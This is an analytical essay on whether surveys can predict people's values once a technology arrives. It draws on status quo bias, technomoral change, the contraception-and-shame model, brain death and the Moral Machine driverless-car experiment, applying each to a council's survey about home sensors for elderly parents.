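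In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank, believing that you were writing a great novel or making friends. Most people say they would refuse to connect. Many philosophers took this to refute hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, because the refusal seems to show that people also value contact with reality.

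But life in the experience machine is both unreal and new. Felipe De Brigard separated the two by reversing the story, so that the unreal life is the familiar one. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

Nearly everyone should choose to leave the machine if people care only about reality, or to stay if they care only about keeping what they have. De Brigard's students were divided, and reality appealed to them less when they were told that life outside was nothing like the life they had known. This suggests that Nozick's readers rejected the machine partly because they did not want to give up the lives they had. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) returns to the case and also mentions risk aversion as a possible influence.

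Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. His later surveys of first-year students suggest that the bias plays a smaller role. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story increased the share who favoured the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking students to choose for a stranger added 12 points. Rewriting the story so that neither life was the stranger's status quo added another 12, so the status quo accounted for 12 of the 40 points.

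Even those 12 points may not all be bias. Being unplugged would mean losing everyone you know, so someone who refuses for the sake of her friends has a good reason. Survey answers about sensors are ambiguous in the same way, because a resident who says no may dislike change itself or may value something in her present life that the sensors would take away.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to tell when opposition to a change deserves suspicion. Their main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence, but the method should work for anything that can vary by degrees. For the sensors, it might go like this:

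1. Identify what the proposal would increase or decrease. Residents think it would be bad if families knew more about what their old relatives do all day.
2. Ask about a change in the opposite direction. Would it be better if families knew less, for instance because daughters visited every other day?
3. If both changes seem bad, ask why the present amount should happen to be the best one.
4. If nobody can give a good reason, suspect status quo bias.

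The test assumes that a small change would improve most possible amounts, so it would be a coincidence if the present one could not be improved that way. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often explain the coincidence. Evolution has probably given human hearts about the right size for human bodies. The United States might be better off with metric units, but the expense and disruption of switching could outweigh the benefits. A change may also risk losses larger than any likely gain.

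The best amount of visiting is likely to change once sensors exist, because families will be able to find out more without a trip across town. Marta's neighbours reply that families can already visit as often as they please, so they have probably settled on something close to the best amount. This is a fair answer for the world before sensors, but families made that choice when finding out more required the trip.

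Bostrom and Ord also describe a stronger version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, but a gene therapy can permanently raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will end up cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the higher intelligence is acceptable then, it would have been good to use the therapy even without the poison.

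The equivalent for the sensors would be a neighbour who looks in on Marta's father every morning and then moves away. Marta buys sensors to replace him, and later he moves back. If she would keep the sensors anyway, perhaps they were worth having all along. But living with them may have changed what she cares about. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people in their example might have got used to the therapy, and think the effect would be too small to matter. It is harder to be as confident about something a family uses every day.

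Both tests assess only whether a change would have good consequences, so they can't be used to answer a resident who thinks that monitoring an old man without asking him wrongs him, however well it turns out. The simple test also gives a less definite result for very large changes.

### Can it be reasonable to prefer what exists?

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines it as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo, and argues that this is sometimes fully rational. His first example is New Coke, which Coca-Cola introduced in 1985 after it did much better than the old recipe in blind taste tests. Customers didn't dislike the new taste but objected because the company had withdrawn the original, so it would be odd to tell them they had misjudged the flavour.

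Nebel's defence is that it can be reasonable to favour valuable things that already exist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued similarly that it would be wrong to destroy something valuable just to replace it with something slightly better. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel compares three justifications for the intuition that people should sometimes keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something equally or more valuable. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests more loosely that such a deeply rooted inclination probably has some lasting adaptive value. This argument is weak, because a taste for sugar is just as deeply rooted and, as Bostrom and Ord point out, now does harm.

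Nebel's kind of conservatism is convincing for Marta's evening visits, because they are part of a particular relationship and even a substitute that was equally good by every measure would leave something to regret. It is less convincing for electricity supply. Bostrom and Ord describe a study that offered Californian customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Some of these households may have adjusted to their supply, for example by buying a generator, but it is hard to believe that either group was attached to its level of reliability for its own sake.

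For extrapolation, it doesn't matter much whether preferring the status quo is rational. Nebel says his own justification for the preference holds only while something is the status quo. If residents are right to protect daily visiting because it is what they have, then in eight years, when the town is full of sensors, its residents may be equally right to protect the sensors. Their earlier answer would have been reasonable, but a bad forecast of their later preferences.

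### Attitudes just before and just after a policy begins

Approval can shift within days of a policy taking effect. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) proposed that people view a situation more favorably once it becomes real, partly to reassure themselves that they live in a good world. She tested this by surveying people immediately before and after a change everyone knew was coming.

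Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes three sets of surveys by Laurin. When San Francisco banned plastic water bottles in 2014, she surveyed 29 residents the day before and 50 in the following week, and the second group viewed the ban more favourably. In 2015, Ontario banned smoking in public parks and on bar and restaurant patios. She surveyed 127 smokers two days before the ban and 121 two days after it, and the second group played down how much they had smoked in those places. She also surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after his inauguration. Once he was president, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. Views improved even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and who disapproved of his performance at the inauguration.

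The first study is very small, and the first two compare different people before and after, so chance differences between the groups could explain some of the result. The third study is much stronger, and it also rules out the most natural explanation for a rise in approval, that people have seen the benefits, because a presidency can't produce many in three days.

This complicates the case of Stockholm's congestion charge. Traffic fell and residents could see it, but some of the rise in support might have come as soon as the charge began, even if traffic had not fallen. A poll taken months later can't separate that rise from the support won by lighter traffic. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin says that the size of the effect may depend on the person and the issue. For example, American support for abortion rights grew in the year after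 the Supreme Court's decision in *Roe v. Wade*, while opinion shifted less after the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. Approval that rises after a technology arrives is weaker evidence of its merits than it looks, because some of the rise might have happened for a worse technology too.

### Which errors better questions could correct

The council could have reduced some of these errors with little effort. Before asking about the sensors, it could have asked residents to think about how they got used to an earlier change, since a similar exercise sometimes improved healthy people's predictions about illness. It could also have avoided Ellenberg's problem by asking residents how likely they were to give a different answer in eight years, rather than for their best guess at the new answer.

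The council could also have measured status quo bias directly. Half of the residents, chosen at random, would read that the town already has sensors and say whether it should remove them. The other half would say whether the town should introduce them. If 70% opposed introducing sensors but only 40% wanted to remove them, the council would know that a good part of the opposition depended on which situation people took as given, though it would still have to decide which figure to use.

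Rewording the questions is less likely to help with projection bias. The office workers didn't lack information about hunger, and a questionnaire can't make a full person hungry. Changing whom the council asks, and when, would probably help more. The council could ask families who already use alarm pendants, since they have some experience of learning about a fall from a machine. It could also ask Marta once in an ordinary week and again in the week after her father had fallen.

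No question asked beforehand can remove the effect Laurin found, or people's reasonable attachment to whatever exists at the time, because the arrival of the technology changes their answers. The council could raise its estimate of approval by a few points based on other cases, but the shift varies so much between issues that this would be a guess. Asking people afterwards what they used to think won't help either if they adjust their memories, as Ontario's smokers seem to have done. The council should therefore keep the original answers, with names attached if residents agree, so that it can ask the same people the same questions once they have lived with the sensors.

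## How technology changes norms and values

If the council surveys the same residents again eight years later, some of them will probably have changed their minds about what a good daughter does for her father. Philosophers use the term technomoral change for a change in moral beliefs, norms or values that technology helps cause. Some of these changes are fairly predictable, because a rule disappears along with the reason for it. Others involve a value that nobody could have reported in the first survey.

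### Six mechanisms

In 2023 the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra listed six mechanisms of technomoral change. Their list concerns what people believe and do, and leaves open what is really right. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, set out the list before proposing an addition to it. With an example of each, the mechanisms are:

1. **Technology adds or removes options.** With a mechanical ventilator, doctors can keep a body alive after the brain has stopped working, so they have to decide whether to.
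2. **It changes what a decision costs.** Contraception made sex before marriage much less risky.
3. **It makes new relationships possible.** People can become close friends online with someone they have never met.
4. **It changes what people in a relationship expect of each other.** Once everyone carries a smartphone, a colleague who doesn't reply needs an excuse.
5. **It shifts the balance of power.** A bystander with a camera can show the world how a police officer behaved.
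6. **It changes what people perceive.** Ultrasound gave expectant parents a picture of the fetus.

One device can work in several of these ways. Sensors would give Marta a new option, make it easier to know that her father is safe, and might change what her brother expects of her. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but not for forecasting which way a norm will move, since cameras, for example, also let the police watch the bystanders.

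### Contraception and the cost of sex before marriage

Contraception is the most thoroughly analyzed case of a technology changing the risks of a choice. In 1900, about 6% of American women had had premarital sex by age 19. By 2002, 75% had. Approval rose later than the behavior did. In 1968, only 15% of women thought premarital sex was not wrong or only sometimes wrong, although about 40% of 19-year-old women had had it. By 1983, 45% of women held that view, and 73% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex.

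*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) uses an economic model to see whether better contraception could explain both changes. The model is about girls and their parents, and boys play almost no part in it because they can walk away from a pregnancy.

A girl weighs her enjoyment of sex against the chance of having a child outside marriage. In simplified notation, she has sex if her enjoyment is greater than

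*T* = *p* × (*L* + *S* − *F*)

Here *p* is the chance that she becomes pregnant as a teenager if she has sex. *L* is the loss in later earnings and marriage prospects she would suffer from a birth. *S* is the shame her parents have taught her to feel about such a birth, and *F* is the part of that shame she escapes because other girls her age are having sex too.

Contraceptives enter through *p*. The researchers use an annual failure rate averaged over all methods, including no method at all, which fell from 72% in 1900 to 28% in 2002. Teenage relationships are short, so they assume that a girl who has sex is active for only 13% of a typical year. Over six years, this gives

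1900: *p* = 1 − (1 − 0.72 × 0.13)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.45

2002: *p* = 1 − (1 − 0.28 × 0.13)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.20

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terms in the brackets of the first formula add up to 20. Then *T* falls from 9 to 4. A young woman whose enjoyment is 6 would abstain in 1900 but not in 2002, even though she would be just as ashamed of a pregnancy.

Parents want their daughter to be well off as an adult, and in the model they give no weight to her enjoyment of sex. They can discourage her by teaching her to feel shame, but this takes time and effort. They go on teaching until a little more would cost them more than it is worth. What a little more is worth to them is

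*p*<sup>2</sup> × *N* × *R* × *D*

*N* measures how many girls are close enough to the threshold for shame to change their decision. *R* is the extra shame that the teaching produces, and *D* is the damage that parents think a birth would do to their daughter's prospects. The chance of pregnancy, *p*, affects the value of teaching shame in two ways. When it falls, shame deters girls less, because a girl who doesn't get pregnant never feels it. Parents also have less reason to prevent sex, because it is less likely to lead to a birth. As *p* falls from 0.45 to 0.20, *p*<sup>2</sup> falls from about 0.20 to 0.04, so teaching shame loses about four-fifths of its value to parents if nothing else changes.

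But *N* changes as well. As the threshold falls, more girls are close to it, so the same lesson sways more of them. In the simulation, these two effects cancel out until the 1980s, so parents keep teaching about as much shame as in 1900. Then they cut back sharply. A pollster who questioned these simulated parents every ten years would have seen a stable norm for eighty years, with no warning that it was about to weaken.

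### How well the model fits

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues set the model's parameters to match the United States around 2000, including how much time mothers with different levels of education spend with their children. They then ran it from 1900, changing only the failure rate. In a second version they added a church and a state that also discourage births outside marriage, since both had to pay for many of the children.

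| Women who had premarital sex by 19 | Data | Basic model | With church and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6% | 26% | 17% |
| Around 2000 | 75% | 64% | 64% |

The bottom row is a weak test because the researchers tuned the model to a survey from that time. (The survey gives 65%, not 75%, because it includes older women.) The top row is a real test, and the basic model's figure there is far too high, so it produces a rise of only 38 points, a little over half the actual rise. Adding the church and state to the model improves the fit. These institutions did police premarital sex, which accounted for 69% of all criminal cases in New Haven between 1710 and 1750.

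The model reproduces the puzzling rise in births outside marriage while contraception improved. Better contraception lowers the risk of pregnancy for each girl who has sex, but so many more girls have sex that births outside marriage still rise.

The model's account of attitudes is weaker. The researchers assume that the share of a generation that approves of premarital sex equals the share that had it, and then average over the three generations alive at the time. Approval therefore lags behind behaviour only because older women are still alive. Approval tripled between 1968 and 1983. Women who reached adulthood in those years made up roughly a third of all women by 1983, so almost all of them would have had to approve for the change of generations to explain the rise. Some older women probably changed their minds too, and the model doesn't explain why.

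The simulation can also separate the effect of safer sex from the effect of the weaker norm. If parents had gone on teaching as much shame as in 1900, premarital sex would still have risen from 26% to 53%. The decline in teaching adds the remaining 11 points, bringing the figure to 64%. If the norm had weakened first, with contraception still poor, the figure would have risen from 26% to 43%, so by this count the weaker norm accounts for 17 points. Either way, most of the change in behaviour comes from girls responding to a lower risk. Peers matter even less than parents, since the final figure would be 61% without their influence.

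There is some direct evidence that shame affects whether girls start having sex. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a survey that followed American students from 1994 to 1996, and looked at girls who had not had sex when it began. Girls whose shame scores were one standard deviation lower, a fairly large difference, were about 5 percentage points more likely to start. However, the score included questions about religious belief, so it may reflect more than what parents taught.

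### Did the underlying value stay fixed?

In the model, parents in 2000 want the same thing for their daughters as parents in 1900, but they teach less shame because premarital sex is less dangerous. On this account, disapproval of premarital sex was a norm derived from what parents wanted for their daughters.

Some historical evidence supports this, because behaviour also varied with conditions unrelated to contraception. The French Civil Code of 1804 barred the authorities from asking who a child's father was, and at about the same time French hospitals had to start accepting abandoned babies. By 1816 about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage, although many of the mothers had probably come from elsewhere to give birth. An early draft under the same title, by Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2008), adds that in 19th-century Scotland births outside marriage were much more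 common in the Lowlands than in the more settled Highlands. Lowland farm workers moved around, so a young man could easily disappear.

But the value stays fixed only for the parents. The daughter's shame is part of what she cares about. If a pollster asked her, she might sincerely say that sex before marriage is wrong, without thinking about her future earnings. Parents can hold a rule for a practical reason, and their children can come to hold it as a value in its own right. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also imagine a girl who moves at about 15 from a country with poor contraception to one with good contraception. In the model, she is less likely to have sex than girls who grew up in the new country, because she still feels the shame she grew up with.

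Many Americans dropped the rule against premarital sex once better contraception had removed much of the reason for it, but many others kept it. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, cite surveys in which the share who thought premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. Half a century after the contraceptive pill arrived, a large minority still did not give this answer, and many of them presumably had reasons for the rule besides avoiding pregnancy.

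Acceptance of homosexuality also grew over the same period, which lower condom failure rates can't directly explain because pregnancy was never a risk between same-sex partners. Hopster and colleagues suggest that the link is indirect, because once most people had separated sex from reproduction in their own lives, it became harder to argue that sex is legitimate only if it could produce a child. This looks more like a change in what people think sex is for than a reassessment of its risks.

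### Rival explanations

Scholars have also credited rising individualism and women's move into paid work. But in the model, closing the pay gap between men and women lowers premarital sex slightly, from 64% to 61%, because a woman who can earn a good wage has more to lose from an early birth. Paid work could still have mattered in a way the model leaves out, by making women less dependent on finding a husband.

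Another explanation is that changes in values lead to new technology. Margaret Sanger, who founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without fear of pregnancy. In the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped to pay for the research that led to the contraceptive pill. In this case, at least, some people's values had changed before the pill existed, and that was one reason it was developed.

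The model also can't be tested on the earlier sexual revolution that historians describe in the 1920s, because it assumes that failure rates fell in a straight line from 1900 to 1960. Better technology was only part of the reason they fell. The share of teenagers using any contraception also doubled, from 40% to 80%, and teenagers may be more willing to buy condoms when sex is less shameful. Some of what the model treats as a cause of the weaker norm could therefore be an effect of it.

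Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think the pill made very little difference to teenagers, while Hopster and colleagues treat it as a key part of the wider change among adults. Both could be right. Contraception seems best described as an enabling cause, as Hopster and colleagues put it. The change would have been difficult without contraception, but better contraception did not make it inevitable.

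Making a practice safer doesn't always strengthen it, either. In 18th-century Britain, duellists increasingly used pistols instead of swords. Early pistols were inaccurate and duellists came to agree on a fixed number of shots, so fewer men died. Hopster and colleagues argue that pistols nevertheless helped to end duelling. Shooting took less training than fencing, so middle-class men could take part, and duelling gradually stopped being a way to show that one was a gentleman. The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose research they use, doubts this explanation, because the great majority of duellists in his London records were still gentlemen. If Hopster and colleagues are right, a survey about the dangers of duelling would have missed the effect of middle-class men taking it up.

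### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina, drawing on Dewey, build their account around cases where a new technology leaves people unsure what their values require. In the contraception model, by contrast, people always know what they want and only have to work out how to get it.

Dewey used the word "value" for three things: an immediate reaction, such as a feeling that something is wrong; the result of thinking a case through and acting on the conclusion; and a general idea, such as privacy or justice, that people carry over from earlier cases and try out on new ones. Van de Poel and Kudina use the word only for the general idea. They treat a value as a tool for judging situations, drawn from past experience and shared to some extent by people in a society. Like a hypothesis, it may turn out not to work in a new case.

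Dewey thought that moral inquiry begins with an "indeterminate situation", in which people feel uneasy but can't yet say what the problem is. Suppose Marta gets a phone alert that her father got up four times in the night. She feels she shouldn't know this. But he agreed to the sensors and no stranger has seen the data, so privacy as she understands it doesn't explain her unease. She might decide that privacy covers more than she had thought, or that something else is at stake. She might then turn off the night reports to see whether the unease goes away, and if it doesn't, she has to think again.

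Van de Poel and Kudina argue that technology changes values mainly by creating situations like this. It doesn't change the values directly, because people still have to notice the unease and work out what to do about it. They distinguish three possible results:

- **Value dynamism:** people reinterpret a value for the case in front of them, and its general meaning stays the same.
- **Value adaptation:** the new interpretation carries over to other cases and becomes part of the general meaning.
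- **Value emergence:** existing values don't help, so people develop a new one, which then spreads.

In their own example, Jane and her brother Bob share four slices of bread at lunch. Jane is much hungrier, and after some thought she decides that the fair division is three slices for her and one for him. If her idea of fairness applies only to this lunch, it is dynamism. If she and many others come to think that fairness generally means giving according to need, it is adaptation. In a society that had no idea of fairness, repeated quarrels over food might lead people to invent one. This would be emergence.

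### Google Glass, the right to be forgotten and sustainability

Google Glass, introduced in 2013, was a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection. Google thought of privacy as control over information, and promised wearers control over their own data. This didn't help the people around them, who couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming. Some called the device "the end of privacy as we know it". As people discussed it, they began to describe other things privacy might involve, such as the ordinary courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers. Van de Poel and Kudina see this mainly as dynamism, but also as adaptation to the extent that the new ideas spread to other digital technologies.

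Their second case is the right to be forgotten. At first, the permanent record that the internet created seemed like a benefit. But a teacher could lose a job over an old photograph with alcohol bottles in it, and a conviction could be the first thing an employer found about someone who had served the sentence long ago. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that people could ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. Within about twenty years, many people had gone from valuing a permanent record to wanting to be able to remove things from it. Van de Poel and Kudina call this change adaptation.

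Sustainability is an example of a value that emerged in response to the effects of technology. Plato worried about damage from farming and mining, and the word comes from German forestry in 1713. But until the 1960s most people saw economic and technological development as steady progress. Pesticides that destroyed wildlife, and later the Chernobyl disaster, were among the events that made this harder to believe. Existing values such as efficiency and safety each covered only part of the problem. After a United Nations commission published a report on sustainable development in 1987, sustainability became a standard that people around the world use to judge technologies.

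Van de Poel and Kudina admit that these cases don't fit the categories exactly. The right to be forgotten could count as emergence, if we think a new value appeared. It could also count as dynamism, since a British law of 1974 already allowed some criminal convictions to be ignored after a time, and perhaps the internet only required a new balance between familiar values. This makes it hard to measure how often values change, because two researchers could agree on what happened and still count different numbers of new values.

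Van de Poel and Kudina separately mention a simpler kind of change that the categories leave out, in which a value keeps its meaning but becomes more or less important. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety seem to have gained importance compared with privacy, democracy and economic welfare. This shift partly reversed later in the pandemic. Even sincere answers to a survey in the spring of 2020 would therefore have been a poor guide to what people wanted from a health app a few years later.

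### Brain death

Technology can also change the concepts people use to state their values. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped too. Ventilators could keep the heart beating. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) explains that some patients were then "dead" by the standards of breathing and brain activity but "alive" by the standard of the heart, and that neither their doctors nor their relatives knew how to treat them.

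In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published a report that helped to establish the concept of brain death. If a brain-dead patient counted as dead, doctors could switch off the ventilator without killing anyone, and they could remove organs for transplant while the heart was still supplying them with blood. Under what became known as the dead donor rule, removing organs must not cause the patient's death. This rule fits the long-standing belief that doctors must not kill one patient to save another, but counting brain-dead patients as dead changed which patients it protected.

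On Danaher and Sætra's list, the ventilator counts as an added option. In their reply, Hopster and colleagues accept that description but think it leaves out the most important step. The ventilator made it possible to keep a body going, but people had to decide what to call the patient's condition before they could settle what anyone was permitted to do. Hopster and colleagues use the term "conceptual mediation" for the way concepts turn a practical change into a moral one. They don't add it to the list as a seventh mechanism, because it can operate together with any of the six.

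Hopster and colleagues distinguish three versions of the claim. The weak version is that concepts often play this role. The moderate version is that they always do, because a change counts as moral only if it alters where people apply ideas such as "duty" or "permissible". Answering messages faster would be a new habit, and it would become a moral change only if people came to believe they had a duty to reply. The strong version adds that the concepts themselves must change, as they might if people extended "ownership" to objects in virtual worlds and ended up with a separate idea of digital ownership. Hopster and colleagues find the moderate version plausible but don't try to prove it. Even the weak version causes problems for surveys, because it implies that a question's meaning can change while its wording stays the same.

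Brain death is unlikely to be a special case. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026), in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, point to autonomous weapons and gene editing, which put similar pressure on the concepts of responsibility and health. Hopster and colleagues' other example is "reproductive autonomy", which became important in debates about IVF in the 1990s. The idea may have contributed to Australians' growing approval of donor sperm for single and lesbian women, although the polls can't show that it did.

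Concepts can also prevent moral change. If people keep applying the term "moral agent" only to humans, they can live with intelligent robots without revising their views about who has rights and duties.

People still disagree about when a patient is dead. *Really, Most Sincerely Dead?* (Dudzinski, Krishnamurthy and Ford, 2025) discusses patients on a machine that pumps and oxygenates their blood outside the body. Doctors normally declare circulatory death when blood stops circulating, a criterion that is hard to apply while a machine keeps the blood moving.

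### Are these just old values applied to new facts?

A sceptic could reply that none of these cases involves a change in values. People have long cared about their children's future, about being left in peace and about not killing patients. Technology gave them new facts, and they applied the values they already had. If this is right, the council only needs to describe the future accurately enough.

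The objection fits some of the cases well. It is close to what the contraception model assumes about parents, and it could also explain much of what happened in the pandemic. Someone who has always been willing to trade privacy for safety at the same rate will give up more privacy when the danger is greater and take it back when the danger passes.

Brain death is a harder case for extrapolating stated values. Two doctors can agree on every fact about a patient and still disagree about whether the patient is dead. Lizza (2018), in *In Defense of Brain Death*, argues that biology alone can't determine which concept of death to use, and that the choice also involves metaphysical, moral, social and cultural considerations. If so, people in 1900 who fully understood ventilators would still have had to choose a concept of death. It is doubtful that their existing view of what makes someone a living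 person could have settled the choice, because most of them had never needed a view that distinguished between the heart and the brain.

The model also poses a problem for the sceptic, because a girl in 2000 feels less shame in it than a girl in 1900 would have felt in the same circumstances. Her parents brought her up with different values, so she isn't applying her grandmother's values to new facts.

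The sceptic can always defend the objection by describing the old values more broadly, so that sustainability becomes care for future generations and the right to be forgotten becomes mercy. Perhaps no value is ever new when described this way, but the broader the description, the less it helps with any particular question. Google and the people who objected to its glasses could all sincerely say that they valued privacy. Knowing this would not have helped anyone predict who would win the argument, or what most people would think once it was over. An old value that leaves the answer open is therefore not much more useful for extrapolation than a value that doesn't exist yet.

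### What each kind of change does to an extrapolation

The different kinds of change would affect the council's survey in different ways.

| Kind of change | How it might happen in Marta's town | What goes wrong with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| A derived norm loses its purpose | Sensors detect falls, so people stop thinking they must visit daily | Answers about the norm expire, but answers about old people's welfare still hold |
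| A value gains or loses weight | After a bad winter, residents care more about safety | The survey lists the right concerns but gives the wrong balance between them |
| Value dynamism | Residents decide that a daughter's app doesn't invade her father's privacy | Residents still value privacy, but this doesn't show whether they object to sensors |
| Value adaptation | "Privacy" comes to mean privacy from strangers in general | A repeat survey finds no change, although residents now mean something else |
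| Value emergence | Old people demand the right to have a bad day without anyone knowing | The council has no answer to extrapolate from |
| A concept changes | Checking the app comes to count as "looking in on" a parent | The norm survives in words while people's behaviour changes completely |

The council has the best chance of predicting change when a norm is derived. It could ask residents why they think a daughter should visit every day, and whether working sensors would change their view. But the contraception case suggests that people may have absorbed the rule so thoroughly that they can't give its original reason. It also suggests that even if the council identifies the reason correctly, it can't easily tell when the norm will weaken, or whether it will weaken in every group at once.

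Changes in meaning are easier to miss than changes in opinion. If 80% of residents say in both surveys that privacy is very important, the council will probably report that values have been stable. It could check by describing the same few situations in both surveys, such as a neighbour reading the sensor data or a son checking it at work, and asking whether each one invades the old person's privacy. Different answers would show that residents now mean something different by privacy. This would help the council detect the change afterwards, but not predict it.

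Asking people about their existing values cannot predict value emergence. Someone has to imagine the unease that the technology might cause, which is the purpose of scenario methods.

A new option can also make an old survey answer a better guide to people's behaviour than it was when they gave it. In a 2015 American survey, nearly a third of people said that animals should have the same rights as people. Few of them can have lived by this, and Hopster and colleagues note that meat production in North America has been rising since the 1960s. Many people who dislike factory farming also like the taste of meat and find the substitutes disappointing. If meat grown without animals becomes cheap and tastes the same, they will be able to act on their stated value without giving up much.

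## Whether findings carry from one culture to another

Suppose a council in another country is considering home sensors and, to save money, reuses the survey from Marta's town. It assumes that answers given today will still hold in eight years, and that Marta's neighbours can represent people who grew up somewhere else. Cultural variation in values gives reason to doubt the second assumption. Danaher cites a comparison by the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which Western liberal communities embrace the individual self and righteous anger, while Buddhist communities usually play down the value of both.

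### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to compare countries' views on a technology before it arrived was about driverless cars. In June 2016, researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

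Each session had 13 crashes. In every one, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. One crash was entirely random. The other 12 tested six of the nine preferences studied, with two crashes for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The software tested the remaining three by randomly varying whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would survive if the car did nothing.

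For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often players spared characters who had it than characters who didn't. The difference for age was 0.49, which means that when a young group faced an old one, players spared the young group about 74.5% of the time and the old group about 25.5%. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young over old. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. Among the 492,921 players who described themselves, none of six characteristics, including age, income and religion, reversed any preference.

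### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players by giving each country nine scores, one per preference. A computer then grouped the countries with the most similar scores into three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The "Southern" cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The same clusters appeared among players who had looked only at the pictures, so translation probably didn't create them.

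The clusters differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. Eastern players favoured young people and people of high status much less than Western players did, and Southern players favoured both groups more. Southern players also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters favoured pedestrians who crossed legally to about the same degree.

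Researchers have already begun applying these scores to other technologies. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapts three of the dilemmas to non-fatal situations for robots controlled by language models. Its national scores come from the Moral Machine's website, which scales them so that the lowest of 117 countries gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
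|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that Japanese players' preference for sparing the larger group was the weakest of the 117, not that they were indifferent to how many people died. On the original scale, the scores in Awad and colleagues' chart range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so even players in the lowest-scoring countries spared the larger group about 70% of the time.

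National scores also correlated with features of each country. Players in individualistic countries more strongly preferred saving the larger number of people and saving the young. Players in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. Players favoured high-status characters more in countries with greater income inequality, and favoured women more in countries where women had better prospects for health and survival.

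Countries culturally closer to the United States, by a measure based on the World Values Survey, tended to give answers closer to American ones. The rank correlation was 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank (0.49² ≈ 0.24). A carmaker that used cultural distance to guess a country's answers would do better than chance but often be wrong.

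### Who played

Most players were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. In reply, Awad and colleagues weighted the American players' answers to match the US population in sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. The researchers also argue that the players resemble the people most likely to use driverless cars early.

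The reweighting is reassuring about the United States, but it can't correct for things nobody measured, such as a taste for online games. The problem could well be worse elsewhere. In a country where few people are online, the players may have more in common with American players than with other people in their own country. If so, the experiment would understate how much countries differ.

### What players could not say

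Players of the Moral Machine had to choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this hides a preference for equality. They asked 2,352 Americans and Britons how driverless cars should be programmed. Among people given only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but among those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and the elderly equally, which contradicts one of the Moral Machine's three main findings.

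Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that the new option, equal treatment, was attractive partly because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. It could equally have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, although 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

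The Moral Machine's team also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Players could treat both groups equally by setting a slider to the middle, and they mostly did so for gender and fitness, but not for age. They also chose equality for social status, although they favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. This is decent evidence that the preference for the young isn't just a product of forced choice. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier decisions, which may have influenced where the player left it.

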